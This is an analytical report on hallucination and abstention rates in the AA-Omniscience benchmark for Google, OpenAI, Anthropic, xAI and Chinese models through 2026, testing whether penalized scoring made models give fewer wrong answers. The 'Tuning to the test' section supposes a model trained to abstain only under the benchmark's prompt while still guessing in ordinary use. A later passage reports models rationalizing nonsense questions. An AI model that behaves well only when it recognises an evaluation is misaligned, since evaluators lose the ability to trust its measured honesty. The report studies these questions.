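Developers say little about how they train models to abstain, so the best evidence of a change is how the models answer. Artificial Analysis has tested models from every large developer on AA-Omniscience since November 2025, and several recent models give far fewer wrong answers than their predecessors. The timing suggests that penalized scoring may have contributed in some cases, but no developer appears to have published evidence that it did.

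### Results on the first set of questions

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of 100 questions, the model therefore got 57 right and about 37 wrong (86% of the other 43). Subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones gives a net score of 20, which matches the April 2026 leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues.

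Some press accounts misread the rate. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* reported 1.51 wrong answers for every correct one, which is 86 divided by 57. That would mean 57 correct and 86 wrong answers to 100 questions. The model actually gave 37 wrong answers for every 57 correct ones, a ratio of about 0.65.

The table shows the same calculation for models from four developers. It covers only version 1 of the benchmark, because version 1.1 has different questions. Most of the figures come from the March 2026 leaderboard, where Jackson and colleagues list each model's accuracy and hallucination rate. The words in brackets are reasoning settings.

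| Model | Results from | Right per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2026 | 39 | 87% | 53 | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | March 2026 | 56 | 91% | 40 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55 | 50% | 22 | 33 |
| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| o3 | March 2026 | 38 | 87% | 54 | −15 |
| GPT-5 (high) | March 2026 | 41 | 82% | 49 | −8 |
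| GPT-5.1 (high) | March 2026 | 38 | 51% | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | March 2026 | 44 | 80% | 45 | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57 | 86% | 37 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | September 2026 | Not given | 92% | About 40 | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September 2026 | Not given | 51% | About 20 | Not given |
| **Anthropic** | | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | About 49% | 31 | 5 |
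| Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | March 2026 | 46 | 60% | 32 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | March 2026 | 46 | 61% | 33 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | April 2026 | About 46 | 36% | About 20 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67 | About 73% | 24 | 43 |
| **xAI** | | | | | |
| Grok 4 | March 2026 | 41 | 64% | 38 | 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 35 at most | 22% | 14 to 22 | 20 at most |
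| Grok 4.20 v2 | April 2026 | 32 at most | 17% | 12 to 17 | 20 at most |

Some of these values are inferred from incomplete figures. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy follows from its published net score and hallucination rate. For Grok 4.20, the leaderboard gives only the hallucination rate, which is 22%. Neither version of Grok 4.20 had one of the three highest net scores in April, the lowest of which was 20, so at that hallucination rate its accuracy must have been about 35% or lower.

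The values for GPT-6 Astra are less certain. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives hallucination rates for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher, but doesn't give either model's accuracy. On the September leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, Astra's net score at its maximum setting was no higher than 43, so its accuracy was at most about 62%. The table uses 60%. At 55%, Astra would have given about 23 wrong answers and Sol about 45, so the drop in wrong answers is 20 or slightly more at either accuracy.

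The March leaderboard also lists a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.1 Opus. These zeros probably reflect missing data, since neither model has an accuracy figure there and the launch results for Claude 4.1 Opus imply a rate of about 49%.

Small differences in the table may not mean anything. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13, but by March the model's score was 16. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 10 in January to 13 in March. Artificial Analysis may have corrected questions or rerun the models. Whatever caused these changes could also explain a gap of two or three points between different models.

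### Four different histories

Google's models improved in two steps. Gemini 3 Pro answered 17 more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but when it couldn't answer correctly, it still nearly always guessed instead of declining to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but gave 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell with GPT-5.1 and rose again with GPT-5.2. It fell slightly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, rose to 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51% with Astra. Some of the rise after GPT-5.1 reflects a higher reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 gave 45 wrong answers per 100 at its highest setting and about 38 at medium, where its hallucination rate was 61%. Even 38 is more than GPT-5.1 gave at its high setting, so the settings probably don't explain the whole reversal.

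Anthropic's Opus models gave 31 to 33 wrong answers per 100 questions for three releases, until the number fell to about 20 with Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1 then gave slightly more wrong answers than Opus 4.7, but also about 21 more correct ones per 100. Its hallucination rate was twice as high, mainly because the rate is the share of wrong answers among questions a model gets wrong or declines, and Fable 5.1 had far fewer of those questions.

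xAI made the clearest trade of accuracy for caution. Grok 4.20 got at least 6 fewer questions right per 100 than Grok 4, and at least 16 fewer wrong. On a benchmark that scored only accuracy, it would have looked worse than the older model.

### Results on version 1.1

Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% comes from version 1.1. These are the November 2026 results that Artificial Analysis published for the leading models:

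| Model | Right per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | About 59 | 11% | About 5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 66 at most | Not given | 18 at most | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68 | About 69% | 22 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 49 at most | 4% | 2 to 4 | 46 at most |

Argon's 4% rate means it gave at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, even if it got none right. Its net score wasn't among the top three, so its accuracy was at most about 49%. It therefore abstained on, or only partly answered, at least 47 questions in 100.

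Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 50% and Argon's was 4%, but the two models answered different questions, so the 46-point difference doesn't measure the change precisely. The new questions alone probably don't explain a difference that large, though. Fable 5.1 took both versions, and its rate fell only from about 73% to 69%. One model is a weak basis for converting scores between versions.

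### More knowledge or more caution?

A model can give fewer wrong answers because it knows more, even if it is no more willing to abstain. The next table separates these effects by estimating how many wrong answers each newer model would have given with its own accuracy but its predecessor's hallucination rate.

| Change | Wrong before | Wrong if only accuracy had changed | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
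| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 39 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 41 | 22 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 49 | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | About 40 | About 37 | About 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 33 | 33 | About 20 |
| Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 | 38 | 42 or more | 22 or fewer |

Better knowledge accounts for the whole improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 answered correctly far more often, though it also guessed slightly more often when it didn't have the right answer. Artificial Analysis similarly attributed most of GPT-5.5's 14-point gain in net score over GPT-5.4 to knowledge.

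Gains in knowledge explain little or none of the improvement in Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, and only a small part of Astra's. These models answered fewer of the questions they would have got wrong. They may have become more willing to abstain, better at recognizing when their answers are likely to be wrong, or both. AA-Omniscience uses a single prompt for each question and doesn't vary the penalty, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

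Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro, but its accuracy fell by less than 1 point. In OpenAI's case study on SimpleQA, the consistency check removed a similar number of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers, but it also removed 10 correct ones. Either Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at choosing which questions to decline, or new knowledge made up for the correct answers it withheld.

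More computation doesn't seem to explain the change. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used only about a million more tokens (the pieces of text that models process) than Gemini 3 Pro across the entire Intelligence Index. Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Does the timing fit?

The OpenAI preprint appeared in September 2025, AA-Omniscience followed in November, and Artificial Analysis added the benchmark's results to the Intelligence Index in January 2026. The revised version of the preprint came out in *Nature* in April. A model released before one of these events can't have changed in response to it.

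GPT-5 came out in August 2025, before the preprint and the leaderboard, so neither can have caused the high abstention rate of GPT-5-thinking-mini, the preprint's example. The researchers worked at OpenAI and had submitted their manuscript to *Nature* in July, so their ideas could have influenced GPT-5 internally. OpenAI hasn't said whether they did. The full GPT-5 model also improved much less over o3 than GPT-5 mini did over o4-mini. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 gave 49 wrong answers per 100, compared with 54 for o3, while GPT-5 mini gave 41, compared with 60 for o4-mini. These figures are for high reasoning settings where the leaderboard specifies a setting.

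GPT-5.1 came out after the preprint but, according to Artificial Analysis, a week before the AA-Omniscience leaderboard. The preprint's argument could therefore explain why it gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 than GPT-5, but pressure from the leaderboard could not. GPT-5.2, released once the leaderboard was public, returned most of the way to GPT-5's hallucination rate, so any effect the preprint had on OpenAI's priorities didn't last.

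Gemini 3 Pro is a useful baseline for Google because the company had no time to respond to AA-Omniscience before the model was tested. Artificial Analysis (2025) dated its results for the model 17 November, one day after the benchmark launched. Two months after the preprint, the model still guessed on nearly every question it couldn't answer. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months after Gemini 3 Pro, and one month after the hallucination rate entered the Intelligence Index.

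Several other improvements came in the same period. Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 appeared on the leaderboard between March and April 2026, and two Chinese developers released much more cautious models by March. A few months is short for developing a new model from scratch, but developers can use the later stages of training to change how readily a model abstains. The second version of Grok 4.20 was already on the leaderboard by April, with a lower rate than the first.

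#### How much the change was worth

The Intelligence Index gave developers a reason to make this change. The non-hallucination rate had a weight of 6.25% in version 4.0, so the drop of 41 percentage points in Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate added about 2.6 points to its index score. Artificial Analysis reported in April that GPT-5.5 had broken a three-way tie between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with a 3-point lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro would not have been in that tie without its lower hallucination rate.

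Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol under the September weights, and about 2 of those points came from its lower hallucination rate. It tied with Fable 5.1 for first place at 53, so without those 2 points it would probably have come second.

The same incentive didn't always produce the same result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guessed freely and still came first, though it would have gained another 3 points if it had kept its accuracy and matched Opus 4.7's hallucination rate of 36%.

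#### A similar drop in 2024

Hallucination rates were already changing before the new scoring arrived, which makes the timing weaker evidence of the scoring's effect. The March leaderboard includes the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o. Between them, the hallucination rate fell from 59% to 38%, wrong answers fell from 45 to 30 per 100, and accuracy fell by 4 points. These changes came almost a year before the preprint.

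That drop of 15 wrong answers is larger than the drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and close to the one from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer can evidently make a model much more cautious without meaning to, or for reasons unrelated to the recent proposals.

Two models released before the preprint also had low hallucination rates: Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking at 29% and xAI's Grok 3 mini at 25%. But they got only 22% and 15% of the questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon's combination of a low rate and high accuracy is new.

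### Developers facing the same leaderboard

All developers could see AA-Omniscience and the Intelligence Index, so if the scoring alone drove the changes, their models should have changed in roughly the same direction. Several pairs of models from Chinese developers on the March leaderboard can be used to check this, though they are only examples.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 |
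|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | 29 → 27 | 64 → 25 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash | MiMo-V2-Flash (Feb 2026) | 25 → 20 | 68 → 39 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 Max Thinking | Qwen3.5 397B | 30 → 31 | 64 → 61 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20 → 26 | 53 → 66 |

GLM-5 gave 39 fewer wrong answers than its predecessor and only 2 fewer correct ones. None of the four American developers made as large a change in a single release on version 1. Xiaomi's model changed in a similar way, Alibaba's barely changed, and MiniMax's moved in the opposite direction.

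Google's models also differed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model in the same series as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate of 82% and gave about 52 wrong answers per 100. If Google decided to reduce hallucination after the leaderboard launched, it didn't apply the decision equally to all its models. Google may have cared more about its flagship's ranking, which would fit the leaderboard theory. Or a small model may be worse at identifying questions it can't answer correctly.

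These differences don't rule out an effect, because companies can respond differently to the same incentive. But they show that publishing a penalized score isn't enough to make developers reduce wrong answers. Anyone who argues that the score had an effect also has to explain why Google and Z.ai would have responded within months while OpenAI's main models kept guessing freely until September.

### Rival explanations

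#### Customer demand

Companies that use models for legal, medical or financial work want fewer invented facts regardless of any benchmark. A developer could make its models more cautious to satisfy those customers and score better on AA-Omniscience as a by-product. The effect of this demand is hard to separate from the effect of the leaderboard, because Jackson and colleagues present the benchmark as a way for users to choose a model for work in a particular field. Customers may therefore be influenced by a ranking that may itself reflect what they already wanted.

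Demand for accurate answers existed well before 2026, so it doesn't easily explain why so many improvements came within a few months of each other. The growing use of models for unsupervised work might explain the timing. Comparing sales or customer requirements with training decisions would help test this, but developers don't publish that information.

#### Refusals and fallback models

Stricter safety filters can't account for much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement. A safety refusal also counts as not attempted, so stricter filters could make a model appear to hallucinate less. But filters block questions by topic, whether or not the model knows the answer, so they would have removed correct answers as well as wrong ones and lowered the model's accuracy, which hardly changed.

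Artificial Analysis retries each failed request up to 30 times and then reviews any remaining failures by hand, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If every available service blocks a question, the model's score may fall, but the company considers the effect immaterial. It says this about all of its tests and doesn't give a separate figure for AA-Omniscience.

Fallback models make Anthropic's recent results harder to interpret. The September leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 with an "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which apparently means that Opus 4.8 answers when Fable 5 doesn't. Fable 5.1 also has a fallback. Some answers credited to these models may therefore come from another model, and the leaderboard doesn't show how many. The April entry for Opus 4.7 has no fallback label, so a fallback probably doesn't explain its lower number of wrong answers.

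#### Tuning to the test

A developer could also train a model to abstain when given a prompt like AA-Omniscience's. The model might still guess in ordinary conversation, as one of Moon's fine-tuned models did when a question included no scoring rule.

Comparing public and private questions wouldn't reveal this kind of tuning. Both sets use the same prompt and grading, so a model tuned to the format would do equally well on each.

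### Evidence from other tests

If developers made their models more honest in general, the improvement should also appear on tests they had less reason to target. Few such tests cover both the older and the newer models, so there is little evidence on this.

*HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, is a good candidate because its format is very different from AA-Omniscience's. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, followed by questions that build on the model's earlier replies. Models must cite sources for their factual claims. An automated judge searches the web, reads the cited documents and checks whether they support what the model wrote. A model can fail by inventing a source or by citing a real one that doesn't support its claim.

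The lowest hallucination rate in the paper was about 30%, from Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. This isn't comparable with the same model's 60% on AA-Omniscience, where models have no search engine and the rate leaves out questions they get right. Still, access to sources wasn't enough to prevent unsupported claims. A model that abstains on short questions wouldn't necessarily do much better on long answers either, since these contain many claims and the model has to select which ones to leave out.

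The HalluHard paper came out in February 2026, before Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7, Grok 4.20 and Astra, so its results can't show whether the models that improved on AA-Omniscience also improved in long conversations. Running those models and their predecessors on HalluHard under the same conditions would be one of the most informative tests.

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests whether models challenge questions that make no sense. The Decoder (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends more computation on each question, accepted more nonsense than the standard GPT-5.5. Gostev concluded that reasoning models often use the extra time to rationalize a faulty question. GPT-5.2 shows a related pattern on AA-Omniscience, where its highest setting produced 6 more correct answers per 100 questions than its medium setting, but also 7 more wrong ones.

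Gostev speculated that the later stages of training make the difference, at least for models above a certain size. That would fit the large swings between neighbouring versions on AA-Omniscience, but the BullshitBench results don't show what any developer changed in training.

The only other relevant result for Astra comes from OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, where Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's. The benchmark probably measures false claims about the model's own abilities, so the lower rate gives some reason to think Astra's improvement isn't limited to short factual questions. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, so it could have trained Astra for it.

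### Grading the causal claim for each developer

The claim to grade is that penalized scoring, whether through the preprint, AA-Omniscience or a developer's own tests, caused a developer's models to give fewer wrong answers. "Supported" would require direct evidence, such as a developer saying it used a penalty to choose or train a model. "Plausible" means the timing and type of change fit, but other explanations fit too. "Unsupported" means the timing or direction doesn't fit, or something else explains the change better.

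| Developer | Grade | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Plausible | It made net score a primary honesty metric in February 2026, and Opus 4.7 then cut wrong answers by about 13 per 100 at the same accuracy |
| Google | Plausible | Gemini 3.1 Pro cut wrong answers by 18 per 100 soon after the leaderboard launched, but Flash-Lite still guessed freely |
| OpenAI, up to GPT-5.6 Sol | Unsupported | GPT-5 came before the preprint, and the later improvement to GPT-5.5 came from knowledge |
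| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Plausible | The hallucination rate fell by 41 percentage points, but OpenAI hasn't explained why |
| xAI | Plausible | Grok 4.20 gave up accuracy for fewer wrong answers, a trade that accuracy scoring would discourage |

The case that penalized scoring changed a developer's models is strongest for Anthropic, which adopted a penalized score itself and says it trains for honesty. The later rise in wrong answers is consistent with this, because Fable 5.1 gave about 26 more answers per 100 questions than Opus 4.7 and got about 21 more right. A developer trying to maximize net score would accept that trade, though so would one that looked only at accuracy. Anthropic also said it trained Opus 4.5 to recognize the limits of its knowledge, months before it reported a net score, so its training may have produced the improvement without any influence from the metric.

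Almost all the evidence for Google and xAI comes from AA-Omniscience. Google advertised SimpleQA accuracy for Gemini 3, which suggests that a penalized score wasn't its priority in November 2025, but that may have changed in the following months. Grok 4.20's loss of accuracy makes a deliberate choice more likely than if both measures had improved, but the two GPT-4o versions from 2024 showed the same trade-off when no such leaderboard existed.

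OpenAI's record fits worst with the claim that the proposal changed models. Its researchers wrote the preprint, yet GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5. Astra reversed the increase a year after the preprint, but in the preceding months OpenAI had also tightened its models' training to keep them within authorized limits, which could have made Astra more cautious about facts as a side effect. To separate the explanations, OpenAI would have to compare versions of Astra trained with and without a penalty for wrong answers.
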